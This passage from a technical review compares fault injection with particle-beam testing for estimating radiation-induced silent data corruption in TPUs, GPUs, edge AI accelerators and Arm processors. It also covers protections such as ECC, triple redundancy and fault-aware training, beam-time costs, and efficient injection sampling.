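The tuning also affects how reliable the 1.7 is. If engineers adjust an injector to reproduce the failure rates of five networks in a beam and then compare it with the same five, close agreement shows only that the model is flexible enough to fit the data. If they tune it on four networks and it also predicts the fifth, they have evidence that it will work on a sixth. If the 1.7 comes from networks that were also used in the tuning, it measures how well the injector fits and may be too optimistic for a new network. Predicting failure rates on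 a different chip is harder still, since its grid may have another size and produce other rectangles.

An average can also hide large errors. If nine predictions were off by a factor of 1.2 and one by a factor of 6.2, the average error would be a factor of 1.7.

The main benefit of an injector like this is that researchers can study many more errors. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues injected six million faults. A beam that produced one error every five minutes would take 57 years to produce that many. The large number of injections let the team compare fault types, layers, network designs and input images. Fully connected and convolutional layers were the most vulnerable. The paths along which errors spread varied with the input image, especially in networks that use attention.

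The result for convolutions seems to conflict with the neutron tests of vision transformers, in which the network with convolutions in its patch embedding had the lowest error rate. The two results can both be correct, because injection does not measure how often faults reach a layer, and a fragile layer can contribute few failures if it uses little hardware for a short time.

TPU-FI starts from the rectangular error pattern that a particle strike has already produced in the hardware, so it cannot show which circuit to protect. In *The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues (2026) combine neutron and proton tests of TPUs with hardware simulation and software injection to trace errors from their source in the chip to the wrong prediction.

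### A data-centre TPU in a proton beam

Google tested a much more powerful chip, the Trillium TPU, because it is considering data centres in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that accumulated radiation dose and single particles affected different parts of the chip.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. Tests that did not target it kept running correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose any one chip received.

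The processor's logic and on-chip memory (SRAM) were the parts most sensitive to single particles. While running a transformer, the chip produced one silent data corruption per 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload. The researchers trace these errors to the logic and SRAM because some results were wrong even though the error-correcting code in the high-bandwidth memory had reported no errors.

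This ranking covers only the errors that got past ECC. The HBM reports corrected single-bit errors only above a threshold that its manufacturer sets, so the researchers could not count them. Particles may have upset the HBM more often than the logic, with ECC correcting most of the resulting errors.

At the 150 rad a year that Google expects in a shielded satellite, the measured rates give the following numbers of events.

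| Event | Dose per event | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| SDC in the TPU | 14.4 to 20 rad | 7.5 to 10 |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| System-level crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rad | 0.38 |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rad | 0.33 |

The host computer would therefore crash about once every 17 months, while the TPU would cause a system-level crash about once every 33 years. A test that irradiated only the TPU would miss most of these crashes.

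Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a TPU making one prediction per second would have about one silent data corruption (SDC) in three million predictions, which they consider probably acceptable. They are less sure that the error rate is acceptable for training, where many chips work on the same model for weeks. At nine SDCs per chip per year, a cluster of 10,000 TPUs would have one about every six minutes, which could put a wrong number into the model's weights.

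These estimates assume that a rad in orbit causes as many errors as a rad from the 67 MeV beam. In orbit, the dose comes from protons of many energies and from cosmic rays, which include heavy ions, so the real rate could differ. Google plans prototype missions in orbit, which could check the estimate. At the predicted rate, four TPUs would produce about 35 SDCs in a year, enough to measure the real rate to within about a third.

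The transformer tests stopped at the first significant error, so they measured how often errors began but not how long a chip would have kept giving wrong answers.

### SAKURA-I: errors that survive a reload

The SAKURA-I is a low-power accelerator card from EdgeCortix. *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test* (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2024) describes how NASA and EdgeCortix tested the card with 200 MeV protons while it ran the object detector YOLOv5. They narrowed the beam to roughly the size of the main chip, so it missed the card's external memory and the host computer.

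Without radiation, the detector gives identical confidence scores every time it processes the same image. The researchers ran it repeatedly, recorded every score, and looked for changes between consecutive predictions. In some runs they also reloaded the network's weights from the host at regular intervals. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of runs.

| Outcome | Runs out of 126 |
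|---|---|
| No error | 17 |
| Temporary error, objects still correct | 67 |
| Temporary error, wrong detection | 1 |
| Persistent error, objects still correct | 5 |
| Persistent error, wrong detection | 3 |
| Interruption | 33 |

Most errors changed a score slightly and disappeared at the next prediction. The researchers think they disappeared because the chip reloads the model data from its external memory at the start of each prediction, and the data there was intact. In one run, the detector briefly labelled two birds as both "bird" and "hot dog".

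The persistent errors lasted for the rest of the run and into the next one unless someone restarted the system. Reloading the weights did not remove them. In the worst cases, the detector drew false boxes in random places on all the images with very high confidence, and the boxes changed with every prediction.

Fresh weights did not help, so the corrupted state was probably elsewhere, perhaps in control or configuration circuits, although the test could not locate it. Some of the temporary errors may also have had a lasting cause, because repeated errors within a run often changed a score by exactly the same amount. That would be unlikely if each error came from a separate particle hitting a random bit.

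In the 33 interrupted runs, the host lost communication with the card. Engineers call this a single-event functional interrupt, a kind of detected unrecoverable error (DUE). The researchers suspect that the cause was a fault in the circuits that connect the card to the host, or a general hang.

The table does not give rates for use in space. The runs differed in length, and the beam's strength varied by a factor of up to 100. A longer run or a stronger beam gives particles more chances to cause an interruption, so the same chip could produce a different mix of outcomes in another test.

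The SAKURA-II, the next generation of the card, behaved in much the same way under heavy ions. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, found that interruptions were the most common effect and that their cross sections were effectively identical to those of the SAKURA-I. The researchers had expected this because both chips use the same manufacturing process. Persistent errors appeared in an image classifier as well as in YOLOv5, so they are not limited to object detection.

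### Tensil: 39 birds in a row

Tensil is an open-source accelerator with a systolic array. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues built a 16-by-16 version on a reprogrammable chip and had it classify ten photographs from CIFAR-10 in a proton beam (*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, 2026). The system reloaded the accelerator's circuit and the network after every 100 predictions.

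In one block, the first 61 predictions were correct. The next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten photographs shows a bird. Only the comparison with the correct labels revealed the fault. The program kept returning an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds as usual, the operating system logged no related error, the power readings were normal, and a memory test had passed before the block began.

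Memon and colleagues suggest that the sequence came from a corrupted bias in the final layer, a stuck accumulator, or a fault that made the accelerator skip some layers. The accelerator could not have been repeating its last correct answer, because that was "dog". Its output could not have become all zeros either, because the software would then have chosen "airplane", the first class on its list.

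A wrong bias would fit the symptom well. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues had produced the same effect by fault injection, when flipping one bit in a bias made their network assign the same class to every pixel. Tensil's number format has 16 bits, eight of them after the binary point, so one flip in a small positive bias can add 64 to a class's score in every prediction.

At the end of the episode, the scheduled reload should have repaired a wrong bias, but the next block failed to finish. The record does not show whether the same fault caused that failure. If it did, the fault had survived the reload, and none of the three explanations would be correct.

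Memon and colleagues count the 39 wrong answers as one event, because a single corrupted state probably caused them all. Counting them separately would overstate how often such faults occur by a factor of 39. The only other output error they recorded was a block with three wrong answers. With only two events, the upper end of the 95% interval for the cross section is about 30 times the lower end.

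Their checker compared only the predicted class, so it could not detect tolerable SDCs, which can be far more common than critical ones. Memon and colleagues cite a neutron test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues of another accelerator on a related chip, in which 2,886 of 5,985 runs had a tolerable SDC and only 46 had a critical one.

The protons also interrupted the Tensil system seven times. Two interruptions required only a program restart, and four required a reboot or reset. In the remaining case, the computer failed to boot until the operators stopped the beam and switched the power off and on.

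All nine events occurred with the wider beam, which covered the main memory and other parts of the board as well as the chip. This does not clearly show that the surrounding parts caused the events, because the researchers ran all the narrow-beam tests first, and the board had received a larger dose by the time they widened the beam. Only three of the interruptions allow a comparison at the same proton energy, and the result depends heavily on how one counts the failed restarts.

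### Why one-shot injection misses these failures

A typical software test runs one prediction per fault, so it estimates only the probability that a fault spoils that prediction. For a persistent fault, the harm also depends on how long the fault remains:

wrong predictions = number of faults × wrong predictions per fault before the system recovers

Tensil made about 43 predictions per second, so if it had stayed stuck answering "bird" for an hour, it would have given about 150,000 wrong answers. In the SAKURA-I tests, one run had a temporary wrong detection and three had persistent ones. If each persistent fault had corrupted 1,000 predictions before a restart, those three runs would account for nearly all the wrong detections.

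An injector can reproduce some persistent faults by leaving the flipped bit in place. LLMFI, the injection tool for language models, does this when it keeps a weight corrupted for the rest of an answer. But the engineer has to decide how long the fault lasts, and the tool can corrupt only values that software can access. The persistent errors on the SAKURA-I remained after the weights were reloaded, so corrupting a weight would not reproduce them. It would not reproduce the lost connections and failed reboots either, because those did not start in a tensor.

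Beam tests can produce all these failures, but the test procedures often end them early. The Trillium tests stopped at the first significant error, and the Tensil system reloaded itself after every 100 predictions. Memon and colleagues therefore recommend including some long runs without scheduled reloads, to measure how long a corrupted state lasts.

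## Do the methods agree on whether a protection works?

Engineers who add a protection, such as running every calculation three times, often want to know whether the system now fails less often, and don't always need the chip's actual failure rate. Some mistakes cancel out in this comparison. If an engineer assumes a fault rate per bit that is ten times too high, the predicted failure rates with and without the protection are both ten times too high, and their ratio is still correct.

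Fault injection overstates a protection's benefit when it misses failures that the protection does not prevent. Suppose a program fails at 120 FIT, and 20 of those FIT come from a scheduler that the injector cannot reach. If a protection cuts the other 100 FIT to 10 but leaves the scheduler's 20 unchanged, the true rate falls from 120 to 30 FIT, a fourfold improvement. The injection test would show a tenfold improvement because it would measure only the drop from 100 to 10.

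### Running every thread three times

Yang and colleagues applied triple redundancy to the 23 GPU functions in their 11 general programs. The protected version makes two extra copies of the input, runs three times as many threads, and compares the three outputs. If at least two agree, it keeps that output. If all three differ, it reports an error, which counts as a DUE.

When the researchers corrupted instruction results with NVBitFI, triple redundancy eliminated the SDCs. When they flipped bits in a simulated GPU with gpuFI-4, the share of faults that caused SDCs fell for most functions, but many SDCs remained, and the share rose in one function of SRADv1, an image-processing program.

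The remaining SDCs come from bit flips in a cache that already holds the final output. These flips happen too late for the vote to catch, and an instruction-level injector cannot produce them, as was also the case on the Arm processors.

Triple redundancy reduced SDCs from the register files and shared memory, but in some functions it increased those from the level-2 cache. An engineer with only the NVBitFI results would not know that the cache now needed protection.

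Yang and colleagues also conclude that triple redundancy often increases DUEs. Their evidence comes mainly from the NVBitFI runs, where the protected programs had more illegal memory accesses, probably because they use three times as much memory. The gpuFI-4 runs produced very few DUEs with or without protection, and most of their non-SDC failures were timeouts.

Both methods showed that protection helped most of the functions when all kinds of failure were counted together. The researchers point out three functions on which the methods disagreed, and one that got worse with protection according to both.

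| Function | Software-level result (SVF) | Microarchitectural result (AVF) |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, first function | Worse | Better |
| Backpropagation, second function | Slightly better | Much worse |
| SRADv1, third function | Worse | About the same |
| SRADv1, second function | Worse | Worse |

Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. With 3,000 injections, a measured rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

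Both measures also overstate the benefit of the protection, because they give the probability of failure per fault, not per run. The protected programs take about three times as long, so each run is exposed to about three times as many particles. Protection therefore reduces failures per completed run only if it cuts the AVF to less than about a third of its original value. Yang and colleagues mention the longer exposure, but their AVFs do not include it.

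### Does ECC reduce critical errors?

In the neutron tests of neural networks on a Tesla K40, ECC reduced the number of SDCs, but a larger share of the remaining SDCs were critical. For YOLOv1, the critical share rose from 8% to 61%. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the rise to square errors, which come from circuits that ECC does not protect.

Whether the number of critical errors rose or fell depends on how much ECC reduced the total, and two papers by the same group give different figures for that reduction. The longer paper reports that the SDC rate with ECC was 21% lower than without it. An earlier version, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), reports that it was 21% of the rate without ECC. The papers differ in the same way on the other two networks, where the figures are 13.6% for Faster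 R-CNN and 22% for ResNet.

For each wording, the table shows the implied rate of critical SDCs with ECC on, relative to the rate with ECC off. The critical shares for ResNet come from slides by Rech (2022), in *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars*.

| Network | Critical share, ECC off | Critical share, ECC on | Critical rate if SDCs fell *to* the stated percentage | Critical rate if SDCs fell *by* it |
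|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% | 1.6 times | 6.0 times |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% | 0.7 times | 4.3 times |
| ResNet | 8% | 16% | 0.4 times | 1.6 times |

The last column is hard to believe, because it is not obvious how ECC could make critical errors six times more frequent. The longer paper also says elsewhere that ECC can reduce the error rate by an order of magnitude, which does not fit a reduction of 21%.

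The earlier wording is more likely to be right, although one detail counts against it. Both papers say that Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times YOLO's SDC rate, and their charts set YOLOv1's rate with ECC on to 1. If ECC cut Faster R-CNN's rate to 13.6% of its original value, the rate without ECC should be above 70, but the earlier paper's chart is marked only up to 40. The tenfold figure may compare networks with different ECC settings, which could explain the mismatch.

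If so, sampling error could explain the apparent rise for YOLOv1. Suppose the researchers saw 100 SDCs with ECC off, 8 of them critical. The same fluence with ECC on would give 21 SDCs, 13 of them critical. The difference could easily be chance. To be confident that the rate of critical errors had risen, they would have needed about 70 critical errors in total, which means roughly 350 SDCs with ECC off. The charts show 95% confidence intervals, but the papers do not give the number of errors. Sampling error could not plausibly explain a sixfold rise, which would be 48 critical errors against 8.

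IEEE DataPort hosts public records of the errors observed in a related earlier beam study, which ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the K40 with ECC on and off, so other researchers can count them.

In a single-bit injection test, ECC would correct every error in the memories it covers, with no crashes. A beam also causes double-bit flips, which ECC turns into DUEs. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* that ECC made DUEs 3.1 times as frequent in an unprotected image classifier on an RTX A2000, a newer GPU. With ECC on, about 73% of the DUEs were double-bit errors.

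### A network trained to resist faults

That study focused on DieHardNet, a version of the image classifier ResNet44 with four changes. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) had introduced the first three in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*.

The first change replaces ReLU with ReLU6, which also limits large numbers:

ReLU6(x) = min(max(0, x), 6)

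If a fault turns 2.5 into a billion, ReLU6 passes on 6.

The second change is to inject about 3.75 million faults during training. For three-quarters of the training images, the software corrupts a block of numbers in the output of one layer, and the errors get larger as training proceeds. The network adjusts its weights to classify the images correctly despite the errors. Training with single wrong numbers instead of blocks had no benefit.

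The third change is that DieHardNet applies ReLU6 to each convolution's output before rescaling it with averages learned in training. ResNet44 normally rescales first and then applies ReLU, but the injected errors would distort those averages. The fourth change, added in the 2025 study, is a filter for invalid numbers, which ReLU6 does not remove.

The researchers tested the network in three ways, using two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100.

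| Test | Measure of harm | Original | DieHardNet | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted layer outputs, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost, in points | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 times |
| Corrupted layer outputs, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy lost, in points | 16.4 | 7.5 | 2.2 times |
| Corrupted instructions, CIFAR-10 | Critical SDCs per injection | 10.65% | 0.10% | 106 times |
| Corrupted instructions, CIFAR-100 | Critical SDCs per injection | 10.53% | 1.80% | 5.9 times |
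| Neutron beam, Quadro P2000 | Relative critical SDC rate | 3.53 | 1.00 | 3.5 times |
| Neutron beam, RTX A2000, ECC off | Relative critical SDC rate | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.2 times |
| Neutron beam, RTX A2000, ECC on | Relative critical SDC rate | 2.7 | 1.00 | 2.7 times |

The paper's summary mentions both the injections and the beam tests, then gives DieHardNet's reduction in critical errors as up to 100 times. Only the instruction-level injection test on CIFAR-10 supports this figure. In that test, 2,000 injections per network caused about 213 critical errors in the unprotected network and 2 in the protected one. Because the protected network had so few errors, the true improvement for those faults could be anywhere from about 30 times to several hundred.

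The largest improvement in the beam tests was 3.5 times, on the P2000, and even that figure may be imprecise. About 6.5% of the original network's SDCs were critical, compared with 1.9% of DieHardNet's. If each network had produced 100 SDCs, the comparison would rest on about six critical errors for the original and two for DieHardNet. The improvement of 1.2 times on the A2000 is so small that the researchers would have needed about 500 critical errors to distinguish it from no improvement.

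The paper also overstates the beam result in a table that compares DieHardNet with other protections. The table gives DieHardNet's coverage of critical SDCs as 93.22%, but according to the text, that figure is how far its critical SDC rate was below its tolerable SDC rate on the A2000. The largest reduction in the beam compared with the unprotected network was 72%.

Part of the gap between injection and beam results probably comes from the kinds of faults injected. The instruction-level test included faults that put random values in one thread or in a whole warp, and random values are often very large. ReLU6 is best at stopping very large errors. If particles cause fewer of them than the injector does, DieHardNet will help less in the beam.

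Fault injection also did not reveal a drawback of DieHardNet. In the instruction-level tests, DieHardNet had slightly fewer SDCs in total than the original network, but in the beam, on the A2000 without ECC, it had 35% more tolerable SDCs. The researchers attribute this increase to the filter for invalid numbers, which increases register use by 16%. Using more registers creates more places where a particle can do harm, but the injection results don't reflect this because they are percentages of injected faults.

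DieHardNet takes no longer to classify an image, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 without faults is 91.3% instead of 92.2%, or about one extra mistake per 100 images. Soft errors at ground level are so rare that DieHardNet would make more mistakes overall, so it makes sense only where mistakes caused by faults are much worse than ordinary ones.

### Automatic protection on an Arm processor

James, Wirthlin and Goeders (2021), in *Investigating How Software Characteristics Impact the Effectiveness of Automated Software Fault Tolerance*, tested triple redundancy on a single core of an Arm Cortex-A9. During compilation, their tool, COAST, makes three copies of a program's data and most of its instructions, and inserts votes before the program chooses a branch. The eight test programs included sorting, matrix multiplication and image decoding, but no neural network.

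In the neutron beam at Los Alamos, COAST reduced the SDC cross section by a factor of 1.6 to 54, depending on the program. The reduction was smallest for programs that relied on code COAST could not change. For example, one version of the sorting test used a library function that COAST left unprotected.

A cross section does not include the extra running time, so the researchers also calculated how much work each program completed per error. By this measure, most programs improved by a factor of 1.1 to 43, but the image decoder and the library version of the sort got worse. They made fewer errors per hour but slowed down so much that they made more errors per completed task.

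The researchers suspected from the beam results that COAST works better on programs with more data, but eight programs were too few to be sure. To check, they injected faults into matrix multiplications of different sizes. Their injector flips bits only in data held in the processor's caches.

| Matrix size | Reduction in error rate with COAST |
|---|---|
| 30 by 30 | 12 times |
| 75 by 75 | 354 times |
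| 120 by 120 | 1,491 times |
| 180 by 180 | 2,940 times |

The trend under injection agrees with the beam results, but for the three larger matrices the reductions are far greater than any measured in the beam tests. James and colleagues say injection probably overestimates the protection because it leaves out faults COAST cannot fix, such as a flip in the register that holds the address of the next instruction.

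Those faults limit how much a protection can reduce errors. If COAST reduces errors by a factor of 54, 1.9% of them remain. If it already catches every error in the data, the remaining errors come from elsewhere, and better data protection could not remove them. Tests that inject faults only into cached data do not show this limit.

In another experiment, James and colleagues changed how the sorting test checked its result. When any wrong bit counted as an error, COAST reduced errors by a factor of 429. When the program only had to produce a list in the right order, the factor was 141, because the unprotected program already tolerated many wrong bits. James and colleagues expect machine learning programs to behave the same way. ECC reduced critical errors less than it reduced SDCs as a whole, which fits this expectation.

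### Fewer bits per number

Storing numbers in fewer bits can also make a network more reliable. In *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (2021), Libano, Rech and colleagues built a small network for recognising handwritten digits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits. They compared three versions in a neutron beam, all with 95% accuracy. The table sets the SDC rate of the 32-bit version to 100. The last column multiplies each SDC rate by its critical share.

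| Number format | SDC rate | Critical share | Critical SDC rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| 16-bit floating point | 78 | nearly 18% | 14 |
| 8-bit integer | 28 | about 15% | 4 |

The 16-bit version had 22% fewer SDCs overall than the 32-bit one, but about twice as many critical ones. Libano and colleagues explain that the sign and exponent, where a bit flip does the most damage, take up 6 of 16 bits but only 9 of 32. The doubling is less certain than the overall fall because it is based on far fewer errors.

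The 8-bit version was best by both measures. It also ran faster, so it completed over six times as many runs between errors as the 32-bit version, counting both tolerable and critical errors. For critical errors alone, it would complete about three times as many.

An injection test could easily miss this benefit. The 8-bit circuit uses 64% less of the chip, so fewer particles hit it. If an engineer injected 1,000 faults into each version's own circuit, the result would not reflect this difference in size. If the engineer then looked only at the share of SDCs that were critical, the 8-bit version would seem worse than the 32-bit one.

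Speed can matter even more than size. On another FPGA, Libano and colleagues compared a small design that reuses a few arithmetic units with a large one that does all calculations in parallel. The large design had 133 times the cross section but was over 1,000 times faster, so it completed over seven times as many runs between errors. If both ran continuously, the large design would fail more often per hour but less often per image.

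### When can engineers trust a comparison made by injection?

The percentage of injected faults that cause errors is a fair comparison between programs with and without a protection only if the protection leaves the running time and the number of vulnerable bits unchanged. Suppose half of the faults in a program's 1,000 bits of data cause errors. If a programmer adds 1,000 bits that the program never uses, the error percentage falls to 25%, although the program fails as often as before. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) analysed how researchers evaluate programs with added protection. The failure count that Schirmeier and Breddemann used to compare algorithms avoids the problem because it includes both running time and the number of vulnerable bits.

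The injector must also reach the parts that the protection leaves exposed, including any hardware or code that the protection adds. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a neural network accelerator with a redundant mode, designed for satellites. Its designers injected 100,000 faults into a gate-level model of each version, choosing from all the storage elements and the connections between gates. Redundancy removed about 96% of the failures. The rest came from the voting circuits and the ECC logic, where a software injector could not have found them. If the redundant version were larger and had twice as many places for a fault to occur, the failure rate per hour would fall by 92% instead of 96%.

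The choice of fault matters most when a protection works by limiting the size of errors, as ReLU6 does. Such a protection looks very effective if the injected errors are enormous values, and useless if they are flips in a number's lowest bits. Engineers should therefore test it with errors whose sizes come from a beam test or a detailed simulation of the chip.

Injection can correctly show that a protection helps, but its estimate of the size of the improvement is much less reliable. The best-case improvement under injection was about 30 times that under the beam for DieHardNet, and about 50 times for COAST. A result showing little or no benefit is easier to trust, provided the injected faults are realistic. A protection that fails to stop the faults it was designed for is unlikely to do better against other faults.

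## What does each method cost, and when can it be used?

Engineers can check a fault injection result in a beam only if the chip already exists and they can get time at an accelerator. Fault injection needs only computers, but the most detailed kind is too slow to test a whole neural network on a GPU.

The table is based on one by Bodmann and colleagues, who rated each method's time, cost, reach and visibility. It splits their single row for software injection into two and adds figures from published studies and price lists.

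| Method | Time | Money | Hardware reached | Visibility of the fault's path | When possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field data | Months or years | Very high | All | Limited | Once the product is in use |
| Beam testing | Hours per program; 1,224 hours for one GPU campaign | High; often $500 to $1,100 an hour | All that the beam covers | Limited | Once a prototype exists |
| RTL injection | Years; about 480,000 hours for one matrix product | Low | All | Very high | Late in the design |
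| Microarchitectural injection | Days or weeks; 1,258 machine days for 11 GPU programs | Low | Most | Very high | Early in the design |
| Instruction-level injection | Hours or days; 10 machine days for the same 11 programs | Low | Values that instructions use | Medium | Once a GPU can run the program |
| Tensor-level injection | Minutes to days, depending on the network | Low | Weights and activations | Medium, inside the network only | Once the network exists, even before the chip |

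Field data take the longest to collect. Even with 10,000 chips that each fail at 50 FIT, a company would wait almost 23 years for 100 failures.

Injections are independent, so running them in parallel can shorten long simulations. The 1,258 machine days that Yang and colleagues needed are for single processor cores, so a 64-core server could do the work in about 20 days. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite 480,000 hours for testing one configuration of matrix multiplication at RTL. That would take 55 years on one computer or 20 days on 1,000, and at five cents per computer per hour it would cost $24,000. A neural network performs many such multiplications, so testing them all this way quickly becomes impractical.

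Experimenters can save beam time by testing several boards at once. Bodmann and colleagues report 1,600 hours of testing, but they had five boards in the beam. If all five collected data the whole time, the beam needed to run for only 320 hours.

The choice of method often depends on the design stage. Chip designers want results while changes are still cheap, but a company that buys finished GPUs has to rely on beam tests and software injection.

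### The price of an hour in the beam

The Canadian laboratory TRIUMF (2024) charged $500 an hour for its high-intensity neutron beam and $1,000 to $1,100 for its other proton and neutron beams, with a minimum booking of six hours. Canadian customers paid the same figures in Canadian dollars.

At that price, the 1,224-hour GPU campaign would have cost $612,000. Collecting 100 silent data corruptions (SDCs) from the hypothetical GPU, which has an SDC rate of 13 FIT, would take 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre. At the flux the Arm server team used at TRIUMF, 1.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, this would take 18.5 hours and cost about $9,300. If only a tenth of the SDCs are critical, collecting 100 critical ones would cost about $93,000.

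Other laboratories charge similar amounts. The Crocker Nuclear Laboratory's *Rates* page lists a commercial price of $1,131 an hour for its cyclotron in California, with a daily minimum of eight hours. Tuning the beam takes one of those hours, so a minimum booking costs about $1,290 per usable hour.

Outside users contribute more than $5 million a year to Texas A&M University's cyclotron facility, which specialises in heavy ions (Texas A&M University, *Gold Standard*, 2025). *Texas A&M Cyclotron Radiation Effects Facility* (Clark, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,081 hours of use in the year to March 2025. Together, these figures suggest an average of about $1,200 an hour. Heavy-ion beams can cost much more elsewhere. *Testing at the Speed of Light* (National Academies, 2018) listed a price of $6,000 an hour at the NASA Space Radiation Laboratory in New York.

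Academic researchers often pay nothing for beam time. The ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, the British laboratory that runs ChipIR, gives free time to academic and industrial researchers who publish their results, according to its *Applying For Beamtime*. Companies that want to keep their results confidential can use a separate, faster route. TRIUMF also gives free access to researchers whose proposals it approves, but charges companies by the hour. So the main obstacle for a university team is getting a place on the schedule.

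### Shutdowns and shortages

Beam time for neutron tests has become harder to get. The ISIS Neutron and Muon Source has run at 80% of its capacity for two years to save money, and may have to cut its running time further (ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, 2026). Its *Beam status* (2026) lists four user runs in 2026, totalling 148 days, and one cancelled run. The accelerator will close after a run in February and March 2027 and stay closed until the autumn. The next call for proposals opens in March 2027, for beam time from November 2027.

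TRIUMF shut down its main accelerator in early 2026 and plans to keep it off for about 16 months, according to an April presentation (TRIUMF, 2026). If both laboratories keep to their schedules, neither will have a neutron beam for part of spring 2027. Only LANSCE, of the three neutron facilities used in the studies of GPUs and Arm processors, could be running then.

Breakdowns can take hours from a confirmed booking. The ISIS run due to start at 08:30 on 17 November 2026 was late because a misdirected beam had caused a vacuum leak, and the target station that supplies ChipIR didn't reach its full pulse rate until about 18:30. In those ten hours, the hypothetical GPU could have produced more than 100 errors.

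Heavy-ion beams are also scarce. FRIB (2026), an accelerator laboratory at Michigan State University, reports that the United States has a shortage of testing capacity and that existing facilities are oversubscribed. It now offers up to 6,000 hours a year at two facilities, about one and a half times the hours used at Texas A&M. But the calendar in FRIB's *Heavy-Ion Facilities* showed no free time at one of the two in July 2026, followed by two months of maintenance.

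This shortage mainly affects chips for space, and more heavy-ion capacity does not help an engineer who needs neutrons.

### Boards, set-up and broken hardware

Preparing a test also takes time and money. Low-energy heavy ions require a vacuum chamber, where set-up and testing take nearly a day. Texas A&M's more energetic beam works in open air, so set-up and testing take a third of the time.

Experimenters also need spare hardware because the beam can destroy parts, as it did in Rech's neutron tests. Even the surviving boards may be delayed, because a beam can make materials radioactive. According to Berkeley Lab's *Beam Request* page, exposed parts cannot leave during the radiation survey, which typically takes two weeks. A team with a booking at another laboratory the following week would need a second set of boards.

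Delays in preparation can be expensive. Berkeley charges the full price if a customer cancels within 30 days of the start date, although it does not charge for hours lost to a cyclotron failure.

Many of these costs recur. The National Academies report notes that engineers have to test the same part again when its manufacturer changes its design or production. By contrast, they can repeat a software injection test whenever they have a free GPU.

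### Getting the same precision from fewer injections

Each software injection takes little compute, but exhaustively testing single-bit flips in the activations of even a small image classifier, ResNet8, took 9.4 million injections. With random sampling, the total can still approach a million if engineers need a separate estimate for every layer and every bit position.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of injections needed by taking into account the value in which the bit flips. Flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous, but it changes 0 only to 2 and reduces 3 to almost zero. A sampling method that treats these flips as the same kind of fault needs many injections to average out the differences.

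TreeFI first runs the network without faults and records how often each value occurs in each layer. For each bit position, it then calculates how much a flip would change each value, and uses a regression tree to divide the values into ranges where the change is similar. The tree repeatedly splits the values at the point where the effect changes most. Each range gets a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, which is higher if a flip changes the values in that range more. TreeFI calculates the scores from the values alone, without running the network again.

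It then shares out the injections and combines the results:

injections in a range ∝ W × √(r(1 − r))

failure rate = sum over ranges of (W × measured failure rate in the range)

Here *W* is the fraction of the layer's values that fall in the range. A range gets more injections if its values are common or if its risk score is near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

Suppose 90% of a layer's values have a risk score of 0.01 and the other 10% have a score of 0.5. The second group gets 36% of the injections. If 1% of faults in the first group and 50% in the second change the prediction, the failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. Without weights to correct for the extra injections in the second group, the estimate would be about 19%.

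Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with an earlier sampling method on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The target margin of error for both methods was 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. RepVGG-A0 is another image classifier, and DeiT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

| Faults | Earlier method | TreeFI |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 activations | 740,354 injections, 7 h 13 min | 34,934 injections, 28 min |
| RepVGG-A0 activations | 1,812,919 injections, 26 h 46 min | 103,552 injections, 1 h 41 min |
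| DeiT-Tiny activations, first layer | 139,778 injections, 40 h 55 min | 1,042 injections, 20 min |
| ResNet8 weights | 753,050 injections, 14 h 34 min | 79,426 injections, 1 h 30 min |
| DeiT-Tiny weights, six layers | 310,446 injections, 100 h 55 min | 48,465 injections, 15 h 46 min |

On average, TreeFI needed 44.9 times fewer injections for activations across five networks, and 11.2 times fewer for weights across three networks. Weights vary less than activations, so dividing them into ranges helps less.

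The exhaustive test of ResNet8 is the best check on accuracy. TreeFI's average errors were within the 1-point target, and it identified the same most vulnerable bits and layers as the exhaustive test. It was also more accurate than the earlier method, apparently because of its weighting rather than its choice of injections. When Bires and colleagues applied the same weights to the earlier method's results for DeiT-Tiny, the two sets of estimates matched.

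How much TreeFI reduces the number of injections depends on a setting that the user chooses. For DeiT-Small, a larger transformer, it needed 15 times fewer injections with the most conservative setting and 72 times fewer with the least conservative. In tests of 88 combinations of settings on ResNet8, 28 missed the 1-point target for at least one layer and bit. The conservative setting is safer for larger networks, because users cannot run an exhaustive test on them to check whether a less conservative setting misses the target.

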